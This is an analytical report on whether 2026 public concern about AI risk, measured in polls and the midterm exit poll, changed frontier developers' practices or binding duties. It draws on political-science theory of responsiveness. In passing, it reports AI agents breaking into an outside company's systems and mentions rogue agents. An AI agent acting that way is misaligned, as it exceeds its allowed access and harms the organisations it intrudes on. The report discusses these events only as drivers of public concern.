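# Whether public concern about AI risk changes how AI is developed and what developers are bound to do

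## What would count as concern changing anything?

Public concern about artificial intelligence (AI) is the share of people who say in surveys that AI worries them or could cause serious harm. This concern might change how companies build and release AI models, or what a court or regulator can make them do. These companies are mostly frontier developers, the firms that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

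In the autumn of 2026, there was a wide gap in the United States between public concern about AI and what developers were bound to do. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of adults thought AI was developing too quickly, in a poll from 24 to 28 September. On 29 September, President Trump and executives of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as voluntary. In early December, Congress still had no clear consensus on what a national law should contain, according to *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (AP, 2026).

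These facts show neither that concern achieves nothing nor that the accord depended on it. The poll came out on 8 October, nine days after the signing, so its published figure cannot have prompted the accord, though the concern it measured may be much older. To learn more, we would need to define what counts as an effect and have some way of telling whether concern produced it.

### Concern is not the same as salience

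People can say that AI is developing too quickly without asking for any particular law or saying that they would vote or spend differently. Salience is how much an issue weighs when people vote, buy or act, and it can be low even where concern is high. A parent may tell a pollster that AI frightens her, but vote on the price of food and use a chatbot for her tax return. Neither her legislator nor the company that sells the chatbot loses anything by ignoring her worry.

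Concern and salience can also move separately. Concern may stay at the same level for years while salience jumps after an accident, and a politician who seems to respond to opinion may be responding only to the jump. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of voters in NBC's exit poll for the November 2026 midterms said AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice. This measures the salience of two subjects at once, so somebody angry about a nearby data center could have answered yes without thinking about AI models.

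### What a developer does between training and release

"Development practice" covers what a company does when it trains, tests, secures and releases its models, as distinct from what it says. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science with contributions from over 100 experts, divides this work into a sequence of stages that overlap in practice.

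Staff first collect and clean the training data, and can already take precautions, for instance by removing virology papers that might help a model assist with dangerous biology. Pre-training then runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and gives the model its broad knowledge. In post-training, the developer refines the model, often with human ratings of its answers, and alternates training with testing until the results meet its specifications. Much of the work to make a model refuse harmful requests happens at this stage. Engineers next build a product around the model, with a chat window, web access and perhaps filters that block harmful questions or answers. The company decides who may use the result: its own staff, paying customers, the general public, or anyone who wants to download the model itself. After release, staff watch for misuse and issue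 updates.

A worried or pressured developer could act at any of these points by leaving data out, testing for longer, adding filters, restricting access, or holding the model back. In the United States, an executive order of 2 June 2026 added another possible step before release, a voluntary government review of the most advanced models (PPC Land, *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*).

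Outsiders can see some of these changes much more easily than others. A postponed launch is easy to notice, but hardly anyone outside the company knows how thoroughly testers examined the model in the week before. Bengio and colleagues observe that developers vary widely in how much they share about their safeguards and monitoring. A postponed launch may also mean less than it appears to, because the company can keep using the model internally.

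### Six steps from a statement to an enforced law

The possible results of concern differ in how firmly they hold. From the loosest to the firmest, they are:

1. A statement. An executive or a politician says that the risk is serious or that something must be done. Nobody has to do anything afterwards.
2. A published policy. A company writes down what it will do. The usual form is a safety framework, in which a developer sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests for and how it will act if it finds them. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025.
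3. A change in observed practice. There is evidence, beyond the company's own promise, that it now trains, tests, secures or releases models differently.
4. An outside check. A body that the developer does not control examines its safety practices. How much this is worth depends on who picks the examiner and what the examiner may see. The September accord asks for such a check but names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out.
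5. A law with penalties. A legislature has imposed a duty, and breaking it has a legal price.
6. An enforced law. A regulator or a court has used the law against a developer, for example by fining it or by stopping a release.

A new safety framework, even a sincere one, is weak evidence that a developer's staff work differently. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review that scores these documents criterion by criterion, gives one developer's policy a zero for evaluation frequency. The policy says, "We typically repeat evaluations as a frontier AI nears or completes training." It scores zero because it ties the tests to no fixed interval or amount of computing power, so the developer could test every week or once at the end and still comply.

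A bill counts as a smaller change than its language suggests. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) describe three proposals before Congress that would give the government power to block dangerous models. They see the move from vague remarks to legal text as real progress, which seems fair. But none of the proposals binds developers until Congress passes it.

The steps are ordered by firmness, which is a poor guide to how much has changed. A statute may require only a document that every large developer already publishes, while a company acting alone may delay releasing a powerful model for months. Change can also skip steps, as when a company tightens its security without announcing a policy, or a legislature acts before any company has promised anything. An unenforced law may still work if companies obey it because they expect enforcement, in which case the evidence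 will be in their practices rather than in fines.

A loose arrangement is sometimes deliberate rather than a failed attempt at a firm one. In *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, Abbott and Snidal (2000) stress that states, firms and activists often prefer softer rules, with less precision, weaker obligations or less authority for third parties. A soft rule may suit a problem that nobody yet understands well, but it also suits a company that wants to keep its options open, and the text of the rule will look much the same in both cases.

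### What makes a commitment binding

A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a company that no law obliged it to make and that it can withdraw. A binding commitment has four parts:

- a duty, stated clearly enough that one can tell when the company has broken it;
- an enforcer other than the company;
- a penalty for breaking the duty;
- no unilateral exit, so that the company cannot cancel the duty by itself.

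Part of this comes from the study of international law. The abstract of *The Concept of Legalization*, by Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, divides legalization into obligation, precision and delegation. Obligation means that a rule legally binds those under it, precision means that the rule unambiguously defines the conduct it requires or forbids, and delegation means that third parties are given authority over it. The paper is about world politics, but it defines obligation for "states or other actors", so the scheme applies fairly easily to companies. For a company, it also matters what the penalty is and how easily the company can change the rule, because a developer that faces no penalty for a breach, or that can rewrite the rule just before breaking it, has committed to very little.

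Each part can be present without the others. A contract between a developer and an outside auditor creates a duty that a court can enforce, and a breach may lead to damages, yet the developer can decline to renew the contract. If a consumer regulator can punish a company for lying about its safety framework, the company has an enforceable duty not to mislead, but it remains free to publish a weaker framework and follow that one honestly. In early December 2026 the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a body that coordinates federal policy on AI, set 31 December as the deadline for frontier developers to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. Whether the deadline makes that promise binding depends on what happens on 1 January to a company that has hired nobody.

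### Telling whether concern was the cause

When a developer's practice has plainly changed, public concern is one of several possible causes. The others, which tend to occur at the same time, include accidents, unhappy employees, lawsuits, commercial interest, pressure from governments and the developer's own test results. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models after their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The immediate trigger was the test results. Public concern may have helped bring about the tests, but that is a separate claim and needs its own evidence.

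The effect of public concern is hardest to isolate after an accident. A focusing event, meaning a sudden and widely reported accident or scandal, alarms the public, but it also directly alarms managers, insurers and legislators. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's briefing, links recent break-ins by AI agents to heightened concern about safety, and that concern to a wave of state lawmaking. The legislators may have acted because voters were worried, or they may have read about the break-ins themselves and would have acted even if the public had been indifferent.

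AI developers can also influence public concern. Heads of AI companies have warned for years that their technology could end in disaster, and some of the public's worry may come from these warnings. People who explain a change also often have a stake in the explanation. Nat Purser, a policy director at an institute that supports compulsory audits, told AP that she was more optimistic about federal rules because the public had become more engaged and states had begun to legislate. She is well placed to know, but she also has an interest in legislators believing her.

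No single test settles such cases. Four checks together can at least make some explanations much less likely.

One test is whether the change followed the concern. If a company adopted a practice before people began to worry, their worry probably did not cause it. The exception is a company that anticipated the worry, in which case there should be some record of this, such as a memo. Similarly, if two-thirds of the public have felt the same way for three years, that feeling cannot by itself explain why a company changed course in a particular week.

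One test is whether the people who made the decision gave public concern as their reason, and whether internal records support this. Press releases are poor evidence because a company gains from appearing to listen and may also want to hide that a lawyer or an insurer forced the decision. Emails, board minutes and sworn testimony are better evidence, but they usually surface late, if at all, so this test often gives no answer for recent decisions.

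One test is whether the company gave anything up to make the change. Many AI developers had internal safety teams before the September accord, as Crowell & Moring note, so a promise to maintain one required little of them. Delaying revenue, losing a customer or giving an outsider access to the company's systems is a larger sacrifice. A large sacrifice shows that something moved the company away from what it would have preferred to do, but does not identify the cause.

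A **comparison** can show whether similar companies or governments under less public pressure did the same thing. If they did, a shared cause, such as a new technical finding, becomes more plausible than concern. This is the most informative of the checks but the hardest to apply to AI, because there are few frontier developers and they watch and copy one another. A firm under no pressure may adopt a practice only because a rival under pressure adopted it first, and the comparison will then hide a real effect of concern.

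In an invented case, the share of people in a country who worry about cloned voices rises from 40% to 60% over one winter. In April a developer called Alder postpones its new voice model by three months, pays an outside laboratory to test it, publishes the results, and announces that it has listened to the public. On the ladder, this counts as a change in practice and an outside check. None of it is binding, because Alder can drop the laboratory next year.

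The timing of Alder's delay fits a response to public concern, but it also fits a response to a bank robbery in March, in which criminals used a voice cloned on a rival's product. Emails released in a later lawsuit show that Alder's insurer refused to cover the launch without an outside test. The survey appears in them only once, in an argument about whether to publish the test results. The delay lost Alder a $30 million contract, so it was hardly for show. Birch, a developer of similar size with the same insurer, sells in a country where few people worry about cloned voices. It also postponed its model and paid for a test, but did not publish the results.

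The insurer, probably frightened by the robbery, is the best explanation for the delay and the test, because both companies accepted them although only one faced a worried public. Public concern is a plausible explanation for the publication of the results, because only Alder published them and the emails connect publication to the survey. If Birch had launched on time and without the test, there would be a stronger case that concern also caused Alder's delay, but the insurer's letter would still suggest another cause. Even then, a single pair of companies would be weak evidence for either explanation.

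## How worried is the public about AI, and how much does the worry weigh?

In the autumn of 2026, Americans who worried about AI clearly outnumbered those who felt hopeful, but the size of the majority depended on the question. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, reported that 73% of adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, with 38% of all adults "very" concerned and 35% "somewhat" concerned. In a Reuters/Ipsos online poll of 1,277 adults, conducted over four days ending on 20 September, 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

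The Reuters/Ipsos respondents were much less certain about AI's effects so far. Half were unsure or gave no answer, while 39% thought AI was having a negative impact on society and 11% a positive one. The 39% was the highest since pollsters first asked the question in March, but the rise from 36% in August is no larger than the poll's 3-point margin of error.

Democrats worry more about AI than Republicans do. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats, 45% of Independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious in an Economist/YouGov poll of 18 to 21 September. The parties are closer on regulation. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in early October 66% of Americans wanted more regulation, including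 74% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans, and only 12% wanted less. Frequent users of AI were more often hopeful than anxious, but 62% of them wanted more regulation, so the demand for rules doesn't come only from people who are anxious about AI.

People also fear different things. Quinnipiac's respondents were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm (52%) than about AI agents doing harm on their own (33%). Navigator asked people to pick their top two concerns from a list, and 44% picked safety and security. That option covered online scams, cyberattacks, dangerous weapons and AI threatening humanity, so the 44% figure doesn't separate people who fear scams from people who fear extinction.

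### "Slow down" and "stop"

Over about two weeks, several pollsters asked about the pace of AI development, or about safety and competition. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* describes AP-NORC's late-September poll, which covered both the pace and the government's priorities. CBS and YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September for CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026).

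| Poll | What people considered | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, in the Los Angeles Times | Whether AI is developing too fast, about right or too slow | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| Reuters/Ipsos, in The Straits Times | Whether slowing down would be good or bad | 55% good, 13% bad, the rest unsure or no answer |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Four options for what AI companies should do | 47% slow down, 30% stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated |
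| CBS/YouGov, in CBS News | Slowing AI or stopping it | Slow down; very few would stop it completely |
| Reuters/Ipsos, in The Straits Times | Which matters more, safe and responsible development or staying ahead of the world | 73% safety, 23% staying ahead |
| AP-NORC, in the Los Angeles Times | How important each of several goals is | About 8 in 10 rate human control highly, slightly under half competing with China |
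| CBS/YouGov, in CBS News | Whether the US must develop AI faster than China | Most say yes |

People who want AI companies to slow down disagree about whether they should stop. In Quinnipiac's poll, 77% wanted companies to slow down or stop, but 30% chose stopping. A campaigner could cite the 77%, and an AI company could cite the 70% who did not choose stopping. The 30% is much larger than the "very few" in the CBS poll, probably because Quinnipiac's option was to stop "until their safety can be evaluated", which makes the stop temporary.

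Answers to questions about China depend even more on how the question is asked. When Reuters/Ipsos made people choose, about three times as many chose safety as chose staying ahead. CBS did not force that choice, and most of its respondents wanted a slower pace and also wanted the United States to develop AI faster than China. The same person can want careful development at home and also want China to lose. AP-NORC's format seems the fairest of the three because people rated each goal separately. Its results suggest that control matters to more people than competition does, but they don't show that those people would accept falling behind.

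Some poll questions include a drawback. Quinnipiac asked about requiring companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 86% were in favour, with 9% against. But the drawback in that question falls on the industry, and a person can support slower AI development without expecting it to leave them with a smaller pension or a worse tool at work. The answer might change if the question mentioned either.

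### The fear is steady and its weight is growing

In October 2026, 62% of voters in a Reuters/Ipsos poll said AI could threaten humankind, about the same share as in August 2025. Between the two polls, AI agents broke into an outside company's systems and a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a public warning about extinction. Neither event seems to have raised the share much. Quinnipiac also got similar results in March and September when it asked whether AI will do more harm than good in daily life.

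Support for more regulation did rise, by six points between December 2025 and Navigator's October survey. Americans also grew more concerned over the year about AI's effects on the environment, according to PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026).

The biggest change was in how many people consider AI a priority. Navigator asks people to choose the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on. The share choosing AI rose from 7% in December 2025 to 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in October, the largest increase for any issue that year. Ten points of that 14-point rise came after August, which fits the news about rogue agents but also fits an election campaign in which candidates were arguing about data centers, the large computing sites that AI runs on.

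Even after tripling, concern about AI was only level with concern about crime and taxes. Inflation and the cost of living were among the top five concerns for 61% of people, jobs and the economy for 44%, and healthcare for 41%. Gallup's pre-election ranking, reported in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026), similarly put the economy, healthcare and the Iran war at the top.

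### What the exit poll measured

The best evidence that AI influenced votes is the November 2026 exit poll, in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, report that 23% said "crucial" and 33% said "major".

The research firm SSRS ran one survey of more than 100,000 voters for AP, NBC, CBS and several other news organisations, and each wrote its own story from it. AP reported, in Boston 25 News' *Republicans were punished in the midterms for Trump's economic policies* (2026), that "only about one-quarter" of voters called AI crucial. This is very probably the same 23% that Nazzaro and Frazin present as part of a fierce backlash. The outlets also disagree on what voters were judging. AP writes "AI", Nazzaro and Frazin write "data centers", and CBS News' *Data centers were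 not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) has "AI data centers".

The 56% also looks smaller beside other answers to the same survey. About 9 in 10 voters called the cost of living crucial or major. About half called high prices crucial, and a slim majority said so of government corruption, roughly twice the share for AI. Voters could also rate as many issues as they liked as "major". When they had to name the single most important issue facing the country, about 4 in 10 chose the economy and about 3 in 10 the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). At most about 3 in 10 chose any other issue, including AI.

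The survey also shows that many voters who worry about AI don't consider it crucial to their vote. AP reports that about 6 in 10 voters thought AI would do more to hurt society than to help it, and NDTV Profit puts the figure in NBC's results at two-thirds, but only 23% called it crucial to their vote. Even a much smaller share could decide a close race, if those voters would really switch candidates over AI.

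It is harder to say whether they would switch. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports on an August 2026 survey of 1,000 adults, in which 48% of those who opposed data centers planned to vote for the Democratic House candidate and 25% for the Republican. The link held after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. But a single survey can't show whether voters chose a candidate because of data centers or liked the candidate first and then adopted the candidate's views on them.

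### Data centers, electricity bills and jobs

Some of the 56% may reflect opposition to data centers rather than concern about AI models. In the exit poll, 76% of voters said they would oppose a new data center in their community. The August survey asked people to explain their opposition in their own words rather than choose from a list. Damage to the environment came up in 28% of answers, quality of life (noise, for example) in 15%, higher utility costs in 10%, and a broad distrust of AI and its industry in 13%. Together, the three local complaints came up about four times as often as distrust of the technology.

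Campaigners interpret the result in terms of their own causes. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centers represent people's fear of being replaced by AI, along with energy prices. Lori Lodes of Climate Power told reporters that the issue "really defined affordability". The CBS results lend some support to Steinhauser's view, since voters who expected AI to do more harm than good opposed local data centers, while those who expected it to help were more open to them. A general dislike of AI may make residents less willing to put up with the noise, even if they mention only the noise.

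Few people who opposed data centers gave jobs as a reason, but jobs are a prominent concern in polls about AI itself. Respondents to AP-NORC's poll gave protecting workers about as high a priority as keeping AI under human control. The same person can have both worries. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told AP that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks, and then brought up the film *The Terminator*.

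The exit poll is good evidence that voters cared about the AI industry, but it only weakly supports the claim that they cared about how developers test or secure their models. The difference matters because a company can respond to anger about water and electricity by building data centers elsewhere or paying for its own power supply, without changing how it trains its next model.

### Which harms make people willing to act

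In a randomised trial in March 2026, Social Change Lab, a British organisation that researches social movements, had 3,467 British adults read about various harms from AI and then measured how willing they were to act. Environmental harms scored 100 on the resulting index, job losses 58, damage to human relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest. Because the top score is exactly 100, the scores are probably relative to the strongest harm, not percentages of readers who would act. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. More than a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

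The petition makes the trial more informative than a poll, but signing one is still a small act, and people who have just read about a harm are not in their everyday state of mind. In Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a funding request for such experiments, the Lab lists the risk that messages effective in a controlled setting will fail outside it. The Lab also names the Climate Emergency Fund among its recent funders, which is relevant because environmental harms came first in the trial. However, the researchers registered their plan in advance, which limited their freedom to shape the result.

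*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a separate message test with 1,063 people. Risks to jobs and to children had the most power to mobilise, and existential risk came last in every demographic group. Extinction ranked last in both studies, though they differ on how much jobs matter.

This is compatible with the Quinnipiac poll in which 73% said they were concerned about human survival, because people can attend a planning meeting about a data center but have no obvious way to act on a fear of extinction.

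The way campaigners usually describe extinction may be part of the problem. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports an experiment in which stories with an identifiable victim raised concern because they were more vivid. The most compelling story presented a catastrophic risk through one person, the victim of a nerve agent that an AI had designed. But the experiment measured concern, so it doesn't show that vivid stories would also get people to act.

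Worry can also show in what people use and buy. In a June 2026 survey of 2,055 British adults, 42% said they deliberately limited their use of AI, according to King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026). They mostly cited privacy and security. A developer that wanted those customers back would have a commercial motive to improve its handling of personal data, but hardly any to test for dangerous capabilities.

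### Other countries want safety too, with exceptions

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a survey of 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Average agreement that AI requires regulation was strong in all seven countries. Because the survey covers other countries and was conducted in December 2025, before most of the events of 2026, it offers a check on whether American polls reflect an unusually tense American year.

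The survey also contained a conjoint experiment, which infers what people value from their choices instead of asking them directly. Each respondent saw two invented proposals for regulating AI and chose one. The proposals varied in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. Because the researchers varied these features independently of the respondents' views, they could estimate how much each one changed the chance that people picked a proposal.

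Aiming at safety rather than innovation raised that chance by 12 percentage points, about four times the effect of either of the other two features. This is much smaller than the 73% to 23% gap in the Reuters/Ipsos poll, but here people chose between whole packages, and the aim was only one of three features that could affect their choice.

The preference for safety was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States and more modest in India. Chinese respondents also leaned towards safety, but the effect was not statistically significant. Respondents in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States preferred government authority to self-regulation by companies, while Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation. People in five countries favoured international rules. In the two leading AI powers, Chinese respondents preferred national rules and Americans had no clear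 preference.

Perceived risk predicted these choices, but left-right ideology did not. The American party gap in the autumn polls may therefore be fairly recent, or it may concern Trump and his policies more than regulation itself. Lundgren and Tallberg also found that respondents with high education, high income and professional jobs put less weight on safety than everyone else. Legislators and executives mostly belong to that group, so the people they know may give them a misleading idea of what the public wants.

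### Do people hold opinions on AI before someone asks?

A common objection to polls on technical subjects is that many people have no opinion until they are asked, and then give whatever answer the question suggests. There is some evidence for this. Half of the Reuters/Ipsos sample did not say whether AI was having a good or bad effect on society, while only 13% of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no opinion on a similar question about their own daily lives. Some of the difference may come from the wording or from how each pollster handled "not sure", but it suggests that a fair number of people choose a side only if pressed.

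Lundgren and Tallberg also had people score each proposal separately from 1 to 7, and even the less popular features, such as leaving companies in charge, averaged above the midpoint. The researchers interpret this as broad support for regulation, but it could equally mean that people approve of almost anything labeled "regulation".

The stable 62% is weaker evidence against the objection than it looks, because a poll's total can stay the same while individuals change their minds in both directions. Pollsters would have to question the same people repeatedly to rule that out.

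Other patterns are hard to explain if people are inventing their answers. When forced to choose between safety and staying ahead, respondents split three to one, whereas people with no opinion should split roughly evenly. Invented answers should also be unrelated to a person's other views, yet people who see AI as risky lean further towards safety, and people who use it often are more hopeful. Respondents in the conjoint experiment wanted governments in charge of AI in policing and warfare but had no clear preference for the workplace. GovAI's research review, *What does the public think about AI*, also finds that opinions vary widely with the application, as one would expect if people are thinking about the question.

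*UK Compass*, a report based on focus groups and a survey of 2,774 British adults, goes further and claims that the British public "has already made up its mind on AI". That seems too strong for either country. People appear to be firm in their view that AI is risky and that somebody should control it, but much less settled on how. When Navigator let people pick three bodies they would trust to regulate AI, 48% picked independent experts, 33% picked a new federal agency, and AI companies and an international organisation got 21% each. In AP-NORC's poll, about 4 in 10 adults trusted neither party on the issue.

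## Do lawmakers respond to what the public fears?

Legislators who read the polls in the autumn of 2026 could tell that most voters wanted more control over AI, but not what kind of control. Political scientists have studied for decades how closely government action follows changes in public opinion, which they call responsiveness. The usual reason to expect it is that politicians want to be re-elected. *Responding to whom?*, a study of how politicians weigh the public against interest groups, treats the vote as possibly the most valuable thing citizens can offer in exchange for influence.

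### How often policy follows opinion

Page and Shapiro (1983), in *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy*, compared changes in American opinion with changes in policy between 1935 and 1979. When policy changed, it moved in the same direction as opinion about two-thirds of the time. The match was closest when the change in opinion was large and lasting and the issue was salient. Page and Shapiro found that opinion affected policy more than policy affected opinion, but they warned against concluding that American government is consistently responsive.

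AI only partly fit this description in 2026. It was becoming a more important issue to the public, but fear that it could threaten humankind was steady and support for more regulation had grown only modestly, so lawmakers had little change in opinion to respond to.

Other researchers compare policy with majority opinion at a single moment, and their results are less encouraging. According to *Responding to whom?*, Lax and Phillips found that American state policy matched majority opinion only about half the time, and Rasmussen and colleagues found a match of 63% in a similar European study. On a yes-or-no question, a coin toss would match the majority half the time. Both studies also found a link between policy and the level of public support, so the very high support for independent AI safety standards probably improves their chances of becoming law, though many popular policies never do.

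Studies that start from poll questions also miss much of what governments decide, because pollsters mostly ask about subjects already in the news. Jason Barabas tried to correct for this in *Democracy's Denominator* (2016) and found little or no relationship between opinion and policy across a broad range of issues. On highly salient issues that attracted media attention, the relationship was negative. One possible reason is that some issues stay in the news because politicians can't agree on them. If so, a year of headlines about AI may signal deadlock as much as coming legislation.

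### Why a new law can make people ask for less regulation

In 1995 the political scientist Christopher Wlezien proposed that the public behaves like a thermostat. A thermostat compares the temperature of a room with the temperature that people have set, and runs the furnace until the two match. In the same way, when a pollster asks whether there should be more regulation, the answer depends on how much regulation people want and on how much they think they already have:

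R = P* − P

The public's demand for more regulation depends on how much regulation it prefers and how much already exists. Governments that respond to opinion add regulation when this demand is high, and the demand falls as regulation increases.

Suppose we could score the strictness of AI rules from 0 to 10, and that the public wants a 6 while the current rules score a 2. The demand for more regulation is then 4. If Congress passes a law that raises the score to 5, the demand drops to 1. Polls will show far fewer people asking for more regulation, although nobody is less worried about AI.

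If support for regulation fell after a law passed, that would therefore be poor evidence that concern had faded. The rise in support during 2026 is ambiguous for the same reason. People may have wanted more protection than before, or they may have wanted the same amount and thought that existing rules provided less of it as AI systems became more capable.

The model works only if people notice what their government does. In *How Does the Public Move Right When Policy Moves Left?* (2022), a Niskanen Center interview, Wlezien and his co-author Stuart Soroka report that television and newspaper coverage gives a good signal of which way national policy is heading, and that the whole public picks it up, including people who know little about politics. A headline probably conveys the direction of policy better than its details, so news of a voluntary accord might satisfy some voters almost as well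 as news of a law. Most Americans still wanted more regulation in early October, so if the September accord had this effect, the effect was small or slow.

People may also care more about results than about laws. In *On Policy Responsiveness*, Wlezien distinguishes what a government decides from what happens as a result, and notes that the two match closely only where governments control most of the result, as with access to abortion. With dangerous AI models, they could differ greatly. Voters can't easily tell whether a year without a disaster was due to a good law or to luck, so they will have trouble judging whether they need more regulation or less.

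The thermostatic model also has a limit. According to *The Dynamics of Public Opinion*, it applies to partisan issues, where voters expect different policies from different parties. On nonpartisan issues, voters can't tell from a change of government where policy is going, so their opinions don't shift in response. AI is currently between the two, since Democrats worry more than Republicans but majorities of both want more regulation. If the parties' AI policies diverge, we should expect public opinion on AI to start moving against whichever party is in power.

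### Whose opinion counts

In *Affluence and influence* (2012), Martin Gilens found that American policy followed the preferences of high-income people fairly strongly and those of poor and middle-income people only weakly. Gilens and Page (2014) then used 1,779 survey questions about proposed policy changes to estimate how well the views of average citizens, the views of the affluent, and the positions of interest groups each predicted whether the government adopted a proposal. With the other two factors held constant, the views of average citizens made almost no difference, while the views of the affluent and the positions of business groups made a large one.

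In 2017, critics Branham, Soroka and Wlezien reanalyzed the same data and found that middle-income and rich Americans agreed on about nine in ten of the proposals. Where they disagreed, the rich got their way only 53% of the time. Because the two groups agreed so often, there are also few cases for estimating whose opinion mattered. Gilens and Page reply that citizens who win only because the rich happen to agree with them have no power of their own. That seems right, but it matters less to someone who only wants to know whether a popular AI law will pass.

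On AI, rich and poor people differ in emphasis, with richer people in Lundgren and Tallberg's survey putting less weight on safety. The larger conflict is between most of the public and the companies that would have to obey the rules. If Gilens and Page are right about business groups, popular measures should pass fairly easily when the industry tolerates them and mostly fail when it opposes them.

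Legislators' attention to issues also matches that of their own party's supporters more closely than that of the general public. In *Who Leads?* (2019), Barberá, Casas and colleagues compared how much attention members of Congress and various groups of citizens gave to 46 political issues on Twitter. The attention of Republicans in Congress had a correlation of 0.77 with that of Republican supporters and 0.34 with that of the general public. For Democrats, the figures were 0.69 and 0.38. On this evidence, worry about AI may affect Congress less when it is spread evenly across the population than when the same amount is concentrated among one party's supporters. But concentrated worry would make AI a partisan issue, and a partisan bill is harder to pass when control of government is divided.

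### Quiet bargaining, fading attention and sudden accidents

Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) explains why business often wins when voters aren't paying attention, based on how several rich countries set the rules on corporate takeovers and executive pay. While these issues drew little public attention, managers usually got the rules they wanted, because they knew more than legislators did and often sat on the committees that drafted the rules. These advantages counted for less once voters became interested, since a politician could then gain votes by opposing business. Schiff's *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (2024) mentions an older term for such quiet bargaining, "board room politics", which William Gormley used in 1986 for complex subjects that few voters follow.

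Under this theory, public concern has the most influence over whether an AI law passes and the least over the technical rules that follow, because few voters will read them. Those rules settle which tests count, what an auditor may see and how powerful a model must be before the law applies to it. A developer that lost a highly public fight over a bill could still get much of what it wanted by influencing these rules.

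Public attention also fades. In a 1972 essay on the environment, Anthony Downs described a cycle in which people discover a problem with alarm, expect a quick solution, learn what they would have to give up for it, and then lose interest as they become discouraged or bored. He thought this most likely when a problem directly hurts only a minority and its causes benefit many other people. AI fits this description fairly well, because few people have suffered from a rogue AI agent and many use chatbots. Attention to AI may last longer than Downs would predict, since developers keep releasing new models for journalists to report on. Even so, legislators probably have limited time to create a regulator or impose a duty on developers. Downs noted that institutions founded at the height of alarm often outlive it, so what legislators create in that time may matter for much longer.

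Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) is about focusing events such as oil spills, earthquakes and nuclear accidents. The public and policymakers learn of these events at about the same time, which makes it hard for officials to manage the news. Birkland found that the events' effect on policy depends heavily on who is organised to use them. After an oil spill, environmental groups could press for rules they already wanted, but there was no comparable movement to do this after a hurricane.

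Several organised camps already have proposals for AI legislation, so we should expect a serious accident to revive it quickly. But outsiders may not find out about an AI accident as soon as they would about an oil spill. If a model misbehaves inside a developer's own systems, the company may know weeks before anyone else and can choose how to describe what happened.

### Tweets about AI from the public and from Congress

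Schiff tested whether public attention to AI leads attention in Congress. He collected about 4.9 million public tweets with the hashtag for AI, 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress, and 5,773 *New York Times* articles, all from 2017 to 2019. He then used keyword lists to mark which discussed innovation, ethics (including bias, privacy and safety) or competition with other countries. A tweet or article could count under more than one topic.

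Attention to a subject carries over from week to week, and two series of numbers that both drift upwards will look related even if they are not. Schiff's first model adjusted for the carry-over and the drift, then tested whether weeks with unusually many public tweets also had unusually many from Congress. The table shows how many more tweets came from Congress when the number of public tweets rose by one standard deviation, a typical-sized swing. The p-value is the probability of seeing a link at least this strong if none existed.

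| Subject of the tweets | Usual number a week from Congress | Extra tweets a week | Increase | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI in general | 6.66 | 1.49 | 22.4% | 0.003 |
| Innovation | 2.28 | 0.46 | 20.2% | 0.015 |
| Ethics | 1.98 | 0.26 | 13.1% | 0.149 |
| Competition | 0.81 | 0.03 | 3.7% | 0.733 |

These figures compare tweets from the same week, so they don't show whether the public or Congress moved first. In the other direction, a similar swing in Congress's tweets went with only 2.4% more public tweets, and Schiff takes the difference as a sign that influence runs mostly from the public to Congress. But the difference may be largely arithmetic, because Congress's handful of weekly tweets varies much more in percentage terms than the public's 31,000. A single correlation can therefore produce a large percentage in one direction and a tiny one in the other. The p-values for the two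 directions are almost the same, at 0.003 and 0.002.

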